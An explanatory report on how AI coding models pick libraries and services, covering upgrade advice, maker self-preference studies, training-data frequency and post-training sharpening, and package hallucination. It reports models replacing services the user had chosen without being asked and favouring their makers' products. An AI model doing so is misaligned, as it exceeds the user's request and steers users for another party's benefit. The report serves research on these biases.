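Models' upgrade advice has become more cautious. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* analyses about 37,000 upgrade recommendations from several models. The share of recommended versions that do not exist fell from about one in four with earlier models to one in sixteen with the best newer ones. The share of cases in which models advised no change rose from about 17% to about 33%.

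Advice to keep a working version is often reasonable. In Sonatype's figures, 93 to 95% of the models' recommendations to keep the current version concerned packages with no known vulnerability. Sonatype, which sells a service that supplies models with up-to-date package data, stresses the serious vulnerabilities that such advice leaves in place. The advice is a problem mainly when the model has not checked for vulnerabilities.

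### Why the newest version is not always safest

The newest release of a package can be dangerous. On 31 March 2026, attackers used a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. These versions installed software that gave the attackers remote access to the user's machine. An agent that must always use the latest release could install such a version before anyone has noticed the attack.

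Some projects therefore wait before they adopt a new release. GitHub added this option, called a cooldown, to its automatic update tool Dependabot in July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had tried it by the end of April 2026. Seven days was the most common delay. The researchers did not measure whether waiting prevented any attacks.

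Waiting is also risky, because a new release may fix a flaw that attackers already know about. Sharma and colleagues point out that a cooldown keeps projects on outdated versions for longer. A sensible rule might be for an agent to choose the newest compatible release that has been public for a week, with an exception for urgent security fixes. This rule would allow the old Kotlin release in the Java 7 project, but would sometimes exclude the version that YUL requires. It would still exclude `actions/checkout@v4` in a new project that has no reason to stay three major versions behind.

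## Tests of whether models favour their own makers' products

No AI company owns pandas or Requests, so a model that defaults to them doesn't help its maker's business. But Google and Amazon sell cloud services and train models that write code for those services, so a model might choose a service because its maker sells it. Popularity could lead to the same choice, because both companies' services are common in public code. Popularity must be the larger part of the explanation in some cases, such as Claude Code's frequent choice of Stripe and Vercel, which Anthropic doesn't own.

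Comparing models from different makers can help separate a preference for the maker's own products from a preference for popular ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Google model uses Google's services in 45% of tasks where several companies' services would do. If models from companies that sell no such services also use Google's in 45% of those tasks, the services' general popularity is enough to explain the 45%. If those models use Google's in only 25%, popularity accounts for that 25%, and the other 20 points need another explanation.

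### Which companies' services models used in 2024

In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) collected examples of software that relies on outside services and sorted them into 30 scenarios, such as speech recognition, translation and payment processing. For each scenario, they found at least five services from different providers. Seven models then wrote Python code for 145 specific requirements, with 20 answers to each prompt. All seven were 2024 versions, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the results describe older models.

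The models concentrated heavily on a few providers. Their median Gini index was 0.80, on a scale where 0 means a model uses all providers equally and values near 1 mean it uses only one. But the favoured company can be unrelated to the model's maker. For example, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6% of its speech recognition answers.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all had suitable services in 15 of the scenarios, which allows a rough version of the test. Google's services appeared in 34.0% of Gemini's code and in 17.9 to 27.7% of the other six models' code. Gemini was 12 points above their average but only six above the closest, Llama 3.1. OpenAI had close ties to Microsoft, but its two models showed no consistent preference for Microsoft's services. GPT-3.5 Turbo used them in 8.6% of its code and GPT-4o in 3.7%, compared with 2.0 to 8.4% for the other five models.

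Market share did not reliably predict which services the models used. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that gives Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%. In the models' code for cloud hosting, Amazon's share was over 30% and Microsoft's was 2%. Popularity in the training data could still explain the results, since it may differ a good deal from sales. The prompts also asked for "open-source services", although the comparison included paid ones, and this may have affected the results.

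### Replacing a service the user had chosen

One of the researchers had asked Gemini to fix a script that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech recognition framework, and Gemini rewrote it to use Google's paid service instead. To find out how common such substitutions are, Zhang and colleagues gave the models code that already used a particular service and asked them to debug it, translate it into Java, remove unused code, or add tests or a new feature.

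The models switched to another provider in 11,582 of 571,057 answers, or 2.0%. They switched most often when debugging or translating, and in only 0.3% of answers when adding tests or features. Google was the most common replacement, accounting for 14.9% of switches.

Most of these switches were probably not self-promotion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made them most often (3.9% of answers), although Anthropic doesn't sell most of the kinds of service in the test. In 13.9% of its switches, the new code called no outside service. Drawing charts had the highest switch rate of any scenario (12.1%), and the researchers suggest that models replaced paid services there with simpler Python libraries. This could save users money, though they had not asked for the change.

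Zhang and colleagues showed 50 people with research or development experience a sample of the altered answers, and 87% of their votes called the answers acceptable. When the researchers pointed out the switch in the Dragonfly example, 66% of participants thought it unnecessary. Participants were not reviewing their own code in the first part, so they may have checked it less carefully.

### Comparing makers' models with outside models

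Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) designed *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* to separate self-preference from general popularity. They wrote 20 scenarios, such as file storage, translation and messaging between programs, and checked that several companies offered comparable services for each. They tested ten models from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba, counting Microsoft's services as OpenAI's because of the companies' partnership. Three other models, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast, served as controls because their makers had no known ties to any of these companies. The study did not include any Claude models.

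Each scenario had four tasks, and the researchers presented each one in three ways: as a plain description, as code with gaps to fill, and as a description with a list of suitable services. The models answered each prompt five times. The prompts required an outside service, so the models could not write their own code instead, which they often did in Amplifying's trials.

The measure of self-preference is the share of a model's choices that go to its own maker, minus the average share that the controls give to the same company. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, used Google's services 47.0% of the time. The controls used them 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9% of the time, an average of 28.2%, which gives Gemini a self-preference of 18.8 percentage points.

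The table gives the results for single answers and for agents. The columns headed "highest elsewhere" add a stricter comparison, based on the shares that Catal and colleagues report. They show the largest share that any other maker's model gave to the same company.

| Model | Own maker's share, single answers (%) | Difference from controls (points) | Highest elsewhere (%) | Own maker's share, agents (%) | Difference from controls (points) | Highest elsewhere (%) |
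|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0 | +18.8 | 44.7 | 71.4 | +39.2 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.8 | −4.5 | 44.7 | 48.5 | +16.3 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7 | +0.5 | 28.7 | 26.8 | +6.9 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 35.1 | +7.9 | 28.7 | 38.1 | +18.2 | 27.0 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 37.9 | +12.2 | 32.3 | 53.1 | +30.8 | 28.4 |
| Nova-2 Lite (Amazon) | 11.8 | −13.8 | 32.3 | – | – | – |
| Granite 4.0 H Small (IBM) | 3.2 | +2.9 | 1.7 | 4.0 | +2.4 | 3.8 |
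| Granite 4.0 H Tiny (IBM) | 2.8 | +2.6 | 1.7 | – | – | – |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 4.4 | +3.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash (Alibaba) | 3.3 | +3.1 | 1.5 | – | – | – |

In single answers, six of the ten models favoured their makers by a statistically significant margin, but two favoured them significantly less than the controls did. Nova-2 Lite used Google's services almost four times as often as Amazon's. Two models from the same company could lean in opposite directions, so a uniform company-wide preference is unlikely.

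For IBM's model, Granite 4.0 H Small, popularity mattered much more than self-preference. It used IBM's services far more often than the controls did, but it used Google's 13 times as often as IBM's.

GPT-5.4 used OpenAI's own services 3.6 points more than the controls and Microsoft's cloud services 3.2 points less, so the difference almost disappears when the two companies count as one.

The baseline is also uncertain because there were only three controls. Catal and colleagues recalculated the differences with every combination of the three. The six positive results stayed positive, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranged from −10.0 to +4.8. The stricter comparison also weakens the largest result, Gemini 2.5 Flash's, since that model used Google's services only slightly more often than Nova-2 Lite did.

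### Stronger preferences in agents

Seven of these models and the three controls also worked as agents in OpenCode, which is not tied to any one model maker. Each built ten-file projects in which four files matched the tasks from the first test, two held supporting code, and four did separate jobs, such as translating messages in a messaging project.

On the four matching files, all seven models favoured their makers significantly more than the controls did. Both Gemini models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nova Pro clearly passed the stricter comparison. GPT-5.4 failed it because Qwen 3.6 Plus used Microsoft's and OpenAI's services slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did.

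The larger project does not fully explain the increase. When Catal and colleagues asked for all ten files in a single answer, without an agent's tools, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 43% of the matching files. When it worked as an agent from the same kind of prompt, it used them in 79%. Nova Pro's use of Amazon's services rose from 23% to 70%, while GPT-5.4 Mini's figure rose much less, from 38% to 44%. They did not establish why working as an agent had this effect.

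The choice of agent program also affects the results. When OpenAI's Agents SDK replaced OpenCode, the gap between Nova Pro and the controls on plain prompts fell from 51 points to 26, and Qwen 3.6 Plus's small preference for Alibaba disappeared.

Some of these preferences were easy to override. When agents received a list of suitable services, a group of models from the makers under test chose their own maker's service 67% of the time when it was listed first and 30% when it was listed last. When it was not listed, they used it less than 1% of the time, although the prompt allowed unlisted services.

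Catal and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nova Pro a first file that already used services from Google, Amazon, or Microsoft and OpenAI (counted as one company). In the four later files, the models stayed with that company 78% of the time when it was their own maker and 50% of the time when it was a rival. This is the best evidence that something other than general popularity affects the models' choices, because each company was one model's maker and a rival to the other two, so differences in the companies' popularity largely cancel out.

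### Why a preference does not establish intent

Catal and colleagues measured what models chose, not why, and they warn against treating the results as evidence of intent. Their controls account for a service's general popularity, but not for how often it appears in one maker's own training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Google may have included good examples of its own services when training Gemini, deliberately or not. The frequency of those services in Google's training data could then still explain the preference.

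The instructions around a model can also create a preference. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes a test in which coding agents had to add AI features to 25 Python programs. Each agent had to choose a company's SDK, the library a program uses to call that company's services. When free to choose, Claude Code running Opus 4.6 used Anthropic's SDK more than 80% of the time, and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time.

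But when the researchers ran Opus 4.6 without Claude Code, it chose Anthropic's SDK only 22% of the time and usually chose OpenAI's. Claude Code comes with instructions for working with Anthropic's SDK. They include nothing about preferring it, but in one run the model referred to them in its reasoning when it rejected OpenAI's SDK. The preference in this case came mainly from Claude Code rather than the model. Free Systems did not run the same check on Codex.

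According to Amplifying (2026), OpenAI's Dots agent publishes the apps it builds through OpenAI's ChatGPT Sites by default. This could be a feature built into the product rather than a preference the model learned in training.

Telling a model its name can change which company it favours. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to match company names with positive and negative words. When the system prompt identified it as ChatGPT, its answers favoured OpenAI over Google on 98% of the words. When the prompt identified it as a rival model, the figure fell to 10%. The effect on more practical judgements was much smaller, often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and none of the tasks involved writing code. But system prompts commonly tell a model what it is, so a company could cause some self-preference without instructing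 the model to favour it. Repeating the coding tests with the models' names swapped would show how much this affects coding.

An agent may also favour its maker's product for reasons other than ownership. In Ong's comparison, Claude Code chose Bun more often than Codex did, and Codex chose Statsig more often than Claude Code did, each favouring a tool its maker owns. But Codex also chose Cloudflare Workers, a service for running code close to users, 40 points more often than Claude Code did, although neither maker owns Cloudflare. Large gaps between two agents can therefore arise without ownership, and this trial included no models from other makers as a baseline.

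A broader survey of recommendations is also evidence against a general policy of promoting the maker's own products. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to recommend brands in 42 categories. Anthropic's models recommended Claude as an AI assistant in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

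## Why training-data frequency becomes a default

The usual explanation for a default such as pandas is its frequency in the training data. Pandas appears there far more often than rival libraries, so a model learns it better and gives it a higher probability, and later steps push that probability towards certainty. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this explanation than for others, and much of it concerns poems, trivia and mathematics rather than code.

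### From counts to starting probabilities

In pretraining, a model pays a penalty at every token: minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that scripts of a certain kind import pandas 60% of the time, Polars 30% and Dask 10%. If the model gives the three names probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, its average penalty is

−(0.6 log q₁ + 0.3 log q₂ + 0.1 log q₃)

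The average penalty is smallest when the probabilities are exactly 60%, 30% and 10%. A model that gave pandas 100% would incur an infinite penalty whenever a script imported Polars. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to match proportions, so a 60% share does not become a near-certain default at this stage. The model matches the proportions in text resembling the request, which may differ a lot from a library's share of all public code.

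The best evidence that frequency affects learning is still Jain and colleagues' test of StarCoder2. The model did far better with functions that were common in its training data. But each task already specified the service, so the test measured how well the model could use a service rather than which one it would choose.

How a library appears in training data matters as well as how often. In their work on libraries that models had not seen, Zhang and colleagues also trained two models on a library's source code and found this an ineffective way to teach them to use it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained models on descriptions of cyclopts, a library too new for them to know. When the text only listed each function's inputs in code form, a model with 4 billion parameters memorised it but correctly answered 2.7% of questions about the order of the inputs. Adding sentences that described the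 same order in words raised this to 31%.

Measures of real-world use predict a model's skill with a language or library less reliably than counts from training data do. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) found that models sometimes did better in less widely used languages than in popular ones, and suggests that the quality and variety of the training data may matter more. *GitChameleon* (2024) found that models did worse on newer library versions, and attributes this to the larger amount of training data from earlier years. Neither paper bases its explanation on a count of the models' training data.

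The most suggestive evidence linking frequency to choice comes from a test about US states. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list the states with a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities closely matched how often the states appear in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. But when asked for a single state, the model kept giving answers such as California and Texas. A model can thus reproduce the proportions fairly accurately in a list even when its individual answers don't follow them. If libraries work the same way, frequency determines which library is most likely, and something else removes the variety from the model's answers.

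### Sharpening when the model answers

Sharpening can reduce variety by turning a moderate preference into a stronger one. A temperature below 1 does this directly. At 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The invented shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which total 0.46, so pandas rises from 60% to 0.36 / 0.46, or about 78%.

| Setting | pandas | Polars | Dask |
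|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Always the likeliest | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely options more often, but this explains only part of what researchers observe. Twist and colleagues noticed that the open models they tested, with default temperatures of 0.6 to 0.7, used a narrower range of libraries than the commercial ones, which default to 1.0. This is consistent with the effect of temperature, although the two groups differ in many other ways. But the commercial models used SQLAlchemy in every database answer. Because a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, these models must have assigned SQLAlchemy almost all the probability before sampling.

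Their experiment with different temperatures shows that changing the setting made little difference for users, but it is a poor test of the theory. GPT-4o-mini wrote the web server in JavaScript in 73% of answers at temperature 0, 63% at 0.5, 68% at 1.0 and 58% at 1.5. At temperature 0, a model should always take the likeliest token and so give the same answer every time, yet 27% of the answers used Python. Tiny numerical differences between runs may have tipped a close decision, or the service may not have applied the setting strictly.

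*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) provides a clearer test. On prompts where every option should have been equally likely, post-trained models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. In some cases, the gap between the top option and its rival exceeded 14 on the models' internal logarithmic scale, making the top option over a million times as likely (e¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 million). Even a temperature of 2, which halves the gap, would leave it about 1,100 times as likely. The study traces this to post-training. Its prompts did not concern libraries, but it shows how a model can have a default that no available temperature setting would remove.

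The way researchers count can also make a preference look stronger. Twist and colleagues' benchmark test counted a library as used in a task if at least one of three answers imported it. If the answers were independent, a library chosen 60% of the time would count as used in 94% of tasks (1 − 0.4³). But the same rule would also raise a library chosen 10% of the time to 27%, which makes the complete absence of Polars more striking.

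### How raters' tastes can sharpen a choice

In one common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that score well. Training also penalizes the model for moving too far from the base model, which has had only pretraining. If raters like familiar text, this procedure shifts probability further toward the answers the base model was already most likely to give.

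Let π₀(y) be the base model's probability of answer y, π(y) the new model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward, and the second measures how far the new model has moved. To find the best π, set the derivative for each answer to zero while requiring the probabilities to add up to one. This gives

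r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) = a constant

and therefore

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Now suppose that the reward has two parts: the answer's real usefulness, u(y), and a bonus for familiarity. The base model's log-probability can stand in for familiarity, because that model gives higher probability to more typical text. With α as the weight of the bonus, r(y) = u(y) + α log π₀(y). Substituting this gives

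π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y) / β)

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than one. If the three libraries are equally useful, the last factor cancels, and the effect is the same as lowering the temperature to 1 / (1 + α/β). With α and β both at 0.1, the exponent is 2, and the shares of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. Raising α to 0.5 makes the exponent 6 and gives pandas 98%. This change is in the model, so it remains when sampling at a temperature of 1. The example treats each library as a single answer, but a real model can write many different programs with each.

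Zhang and colleagues call the preference for familiar text "typicality bias." To measure it, they took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated strength of the bias, α, was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two base models was used to measure typicality. In four other collections, the preferred answer was the more typical one in about 52 to 62% of pairs, depending on the collection and the base model.

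These estimates are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the weight on the whole answer's log-probability would be 0.57 / 200. If β is 0.1, the exponent is about 1.03, which would raise pandas from 60% to 61%. Typicality bias may still have a larger effect, for example if raters react strongly to an unfamiliar name near the top of a program, but the published estimates do not show this.

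This research also did not test the bias on libraries. None of the five collections is devoted to code, and the main experiments covered tasks such as poems, jokes and simulated conversations. The closest evidence on code comes from an older study, *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019), in which Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues rewrote expressions without changing their meaning, such as changing `i = i+1` to `i = 1+i`. Human readers tended to prefer the version to which a language model assigned a higher probability. But programmers who prefer familiar phrasing may still welcome an unfamiliar library.

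In more recent work on code preferences, Mokhova and colleagues had 73 experts rate about 3,000 pairs of Python snippets for complexity, comments, modularity and readability, but did not measure how familiar the libraries were. Developers also use AI models to rate code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that, in chat, AI judges gave more weight than human users to clear explanation and less to detail specific to the user's field. Such a judge might give little credit to a specialised library that suits the task, but the study did not test this.

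### Where variety disappears

Preference ratings cannot be the whole cause, because much of the loss of variety often happens before training uses them. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of one 70-billion-parameter model. The score fell from 45% in the base model to 21% after training on worked examples, and then to 11% after training on preferred and rejected answers. The derivation above applies only to the second drop, from 21% to 11%.

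*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies the same question in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions. It measures how much answers differ in meaning across 15 tasks, three of them about code. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Worked examples | Preferred and rejected answers | Automatic rewards | Variety left |
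|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of six) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think's worked examples came from only two other models, which probably explains why it lost so much variety early on. Instruct was trained on a wider range of sources and lost less at that stage, but it started from Think and so had already been through the narrower training. Turning off Think's written reasoning did not restore the variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the loss is not inevitable, since some models give answers that are too varied.

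Much of the variety lost in code came from removing wrong answers, which was no loss to users. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the decline in variety remained on one set of short Python problems and less than 10% on another. These problems need few outside libraries, and the researchers did not count imports, so the results cannot show whether post-training narrows library choice. They do show that post-training can make code less varied, and that the source of the worked examples affects when this happens.

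### What rewards for passing tests favour

Automatic rewards can create a default even if people don't prefer familiar libraries. Suppose that the model's pandas programs pass their tests 90% of the time and its Polars and Dask programs 60%, and that the model can't predict which programs will fail. If each library is treated as one option whose reward is its pass rate, and β is 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of pandas against each rival by exp(0.3 / 0.1), or about 20. The probability of choosing pandas then rises from 60% to 97%.

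If Polars has the 90% pass rate and the other two have 60%, the same calculation takes Polars from 30% to 90%. Unlike typicality bias, which raises every probability to the same power and so preserves their order, rewards for working code can change the order that frequency set. They favour whichever tool the model uses most reliably, which will often be the most familiar one but may be a rarer one that is easier to use.

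In the best experiment on this process, *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematics data, in which solutions came in distinct formats. They then rewarded correct answers, and the models quickly settled on one format and almost stopped using the others.

The most common format did not always win. In one case, the model began with 62% of its answers in format A and 28% in format B, but switched almost entirely to B, which was more accurate. Doubling the amount of A in pretraining barely changed the initial split, but it made the model settle on A instead, and accuracy fell. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a failure of the training, and in most of their runs the most accurate format won.

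Other work supports this general picture. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that reward training mainly makes successful behaviour from pretraining more reliable. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reward training teaches a model to use the strategy that suits each problem, so a set of problems skewed towards one kind produces answers skewed towards one strategy. On this account, a developer whose test problems mostly involve numerical arrays would end up with a model that often uses NumPy. The experiments did not involve libraries, however, and the account leaves open whether the model would also use NumPy for problems that don't need it.

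### Where a preference sits inside a model

Researchers have also looked for library preferences in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (Rahman, Guha and Menon, 2026) studied CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama3.1-8B. It compared five pairs: Python and C++, PyTorch and TensorFlow, Matplotlib and Seaborn, NumPy and CuPy (which resembles NumPy but runs on graphics processors), and C++'s standard library and Boost.

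Their method is called difference-in-means. For Matplotlib and Seaborn, they generated 100 prompts for each library and 100 neutral prompts that named neither. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the last few tokens of every Seaborn prompt, did the same for the Matplotlib prompts, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = (average for Seaborn) − (average for Matplotlib)

Subtracting the average activations for Matplotlib from those for Seaborn gives a direction. If a layer had only two activations, and the averages were (2, 5) for Seaborn and (3, 1) for Matplotlib, the direction would be (−1, 4). The researchers added a multiple of this direction to the model's activations at one layer while it answered a neutral prompt. They chose the layer using half of the prompts and measured the effect on the other half.

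Without this intervention, all three models mostly chose the common option, such as Python or NumPy. Adding the direction shifted many answers to the intended library or language, sometimes even when the prompt asked for the opposite library. It often determined CodeGemma's choice almost completely, but had a weaker effect on Llama. Rarer targets such as Boost and CuPy were harder to induce, and adding the direction too strongly made the code repetitive or incomplete. The researchers used another model to identify which library each answer used, and they did not fully measure whether the code was correct.

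The experiment shows that a fairly simple change at one layer can control the choice, but it is weaker evidence about how the default normally arises. The direction comes from prompts for a particular library, so adding it may work much like adding "use Seaborn" to the request. A more direct test would be to remove the Matplotlib direction from neutral prompts and check whether the default disappears.

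The experiment also can't show where a preference came from. Pretraining, worked examples and rewards all change the same weights, and any of them could produce such a direction. The difficulty with rare targets fits the frequency account, but Rahman and colleagues did not count the libraries in the training data. Comparing the directions in a base model and its post-trained versions would show more about where they came from.

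### What frequency fits badly

The first difficulty with the frequency explanation is that it may not account for how often models choose Python. Twist and colleagues point out that Python has not historically been the most used language and did not lead GitHub by number of contributors until 2024. An even sample of GitHub would therefore contain a more balanced mix of languages than the 90 to 97% Python they measured. They suspect that model developers include extra Python in the training data or encourage its use in post-training.

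Sharpening could also produce that result from a moderate lead. If Python had a 40% share and three rivals had 20% each, an exponent of 6 would raise Python's share to about 96%. The relevant share is also the one that follows a short problem description in English. Such descriptions are common in tutorials and exercises, where Python may be much more dominant than on GitHub as a whole. The gap is therefore evidence against the idea that output simply matches public code, but not against frequency as one of several causes.

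It is harder to explain why newer models neglect some long-dominant tools, because sharpening cannot make a less likely tool overtake a more likely one. Either the base probabilities changed or something other than familiarity outweighed them. In Amplifying's results, Redux did not appear in Fable 5's answers about managing an application's data, even as an alternative. According to Amplifying's *how ai coding agents choose your stack*, the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google received none of 86 picks for deploying JavaScript projects, although there is plenty of public text about them.

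Recent data could account for some of this. A library's total count includes many years of old projects, while a request to start a new project may resemble recent examples, in which a newer tool may lead. This would still be a frequency effect, but it would depend on how often a library appears in similar contexts rather than on its total count. It does not explain the change from Prisma to Drizzle among models with the same listed cut-off date. Differences in model size or post-training are more likely explanations for that change.

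The frequency account is harder to apply to custom code, which has no library name to count. Frequency may still contribute to assistants writing custom code, because code that imports nothing special is very common in training data. Rewards for passing tests could also contribute if the model trains in a closed environment where it cannot install packages or open accounts. Developers disclose too little about those environments for outsiders to check this.

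Models with the same training cut-off can also recommend different brands. When asked for a feature-flag service, Fable 5 always chose PostHog, while Opus 4.8 chose it in five of nine answers, LaunchDarkly in three and Statsig in one. Amplifying concludes that the training data do not determine the preference. But models with the same cut-off may have learned from different mixtures of data, and sharpening magnifies small differences. With an exponent of 6, a 55–45 split becomes 77–23, so two models that start with nearly even splits in opposite directions could end up strongly favouring different brands.

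### Weighing the other causes

The evidence is clearest for system prompts, because researchers can change them while keeping the same model, as Free Systems did by running Opus 4.6 with and without Claude Code. But system prompts can't explain the defaults that Twist and colleagues found when they used no system prompt.

Curated training examples are a plausible cause of library defaults, but researchers have hardly examined them. In fiction, some models keep writing stories about a character called Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced this pattern to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A few thousand documents are a tiny fraction of a model's pretraining data, but a similar number of worked examples that all used the same web framework might make it the default, largely regardless of its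 share of public code.

Real quality is the hardest cause to separate from frequency. In the derivation, the usefulness term u(y) favors a good tool whether or not it is familiar. Good tools also attract users, who write more public code with them, so quality and frequency tend to rise together. GitHub Actions may be a default because models have seen it so often, because it works well for projects already on GitHub, or both. Counting how often a model picks it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

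Training-data frequency is the most likely reason the older models favoured NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, which are common in public code and easy for models to use. It explains much less about recent agents, whose choices vary with the project, the wording of the request and the program around the model. Post-training probably accounts for much of the near-certainty with which both groups choose, but the evidence for that comes mainly from tasks other than choosing a library.

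### An experiment that would isolate frequency

Researchers could isolate the effect of frequency by inventing two libraries that differ only in name. They would write one set of programs, assign a library to each program at random, and train several models from scratch. Library A would appear in 90% of the training programs for one group of models, 50% for another, and 10% for a third. Swapping the names in half of the runs would rule out a better-sounding name as the reason a model prefers one library.

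The researchers would then ask the models for new programs without naming a library, and repeat the test after each stage of post-training. If frequency sets the starting odds, the base models should choose A about 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. If post-training makes the likelier choice even more likely, the 90% group should move towards 100% and the 10% group towards 0%. If individual models in the 50% group developed strong but opposite preferences, training would be turning chance differences into defaults. To test the effect of rewards, the researchers could make B's functions slightly easier to use and measure how large a frequency disadvantage B could overcome.

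No published study appears to have done this for libraries. Zhao and colleagues came closest by varying how often different formats of math solutions appeared, but the formats differed in accuracy as well as frequency. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) raised or lowered a model's probability of giving a particular answer before starting reward training. This tests the later part of the process, but it sets the probability directly instead of letting it arise from frequency in pretraining.

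An easier first step would be to study Olmo 3. Researchers could count how often each library appears in its training data for a given kind of task, compare the counts with the base model's choices, and then track those choices through each published version. This would show at which stage a common library becomes a near-certain choice, but it would not separate the effect of frequency from that of quality.

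## How often models name packages that do not exist

A model usually reproduces a package's name correctly if it has seen the name thousands of times, but if it has seen the name only a few times, it may produce one that only sounds right. If the registry has no package of that name, the error is called a package hallucination. One example is `react-codeshift`, which looks like a blend of `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, two real npm packages for rewriting code automatically. Callahan (2026), in *HalluSquatting Turns AI Hallucinations Into a Deterministic Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the name had spread into 237 code repositories, and credits the security company Aikido with documenting it.

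Models can easily produce such blends because they write one token at a time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after `react-code` a model gives `mod` a 60% probability and `shift` 40%. Both endings are common in the names of tools for this job, but of the two resulting names, only `react-codemod` is real. The model doesn't check the finished name against the registry, so four in ten answers would contain a package that doesn't exist.

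*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded the nonexistent package `@opentelemetry/auto` one line above the real `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* describes models joining familiar pieces, such as "graph" and "orm" or "wave" and "socket", into nonexistent package names.

Other package names that models get wrong are real names of something else. Willison (2024), in *1st April 2024*, describes an early test in which Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models. One repeated error was `pip install huggingface-cli`. `huggingface-cli` was a real command, but the package that provided it had a different name. A model could make this mistake because it had seen the name often, without combining parts of other names.

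### What the 2024 test counted

The best-known figures come from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at USENIX Security in 2025. The paper tested 16 models on Python and 14 of those on JavaScript, with 19,200 prompts per test, for a total of 576,000 code samples. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% were missing from January 2024 lists of PyPI and npm packages.

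That percentage is a share of package names, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of the programs contained an invented package. Most of the names came from follow-up questions to the model, not from the programs. The researchers collected any install commands in the code, then asked the same model which packages the code needed and which packages would help with the original request. For GPT-4 Turbo in Python, install commands supplied only 1,381 of 76,313 names. In the last question, the researchers also told the model to begin its answer with the name of a package, even when the task needed none.

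The average rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59% in Python, and CodeLlama-7B had the highest, 35.71% in JavaScript. The overall rate of 19.7% depends heavily on how many small open models the researchers included. All 16 models are now several generations old, so these rates are historical.

Spracklen and colleagues also tested whether the same invented names recur. They reran 500 Python prompts that had already produced an invented package, ten times each. The original name returned in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none of them for 39%. Some invented names are evidently stable errors, while others are accidents. If every name had the same independent chance of returning, the 43% would require a chance of about 92% per run, but the 39% would require about 9%.

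The 43% applies only to names that a model had invented once, which favours stable errors because they are more likely to turn up in a first run. In the main test, the researchers also set the open models' temperature to 0.01 when asking for lists of packages, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. If the reruns kept that setting, it would explain part of the repetition.

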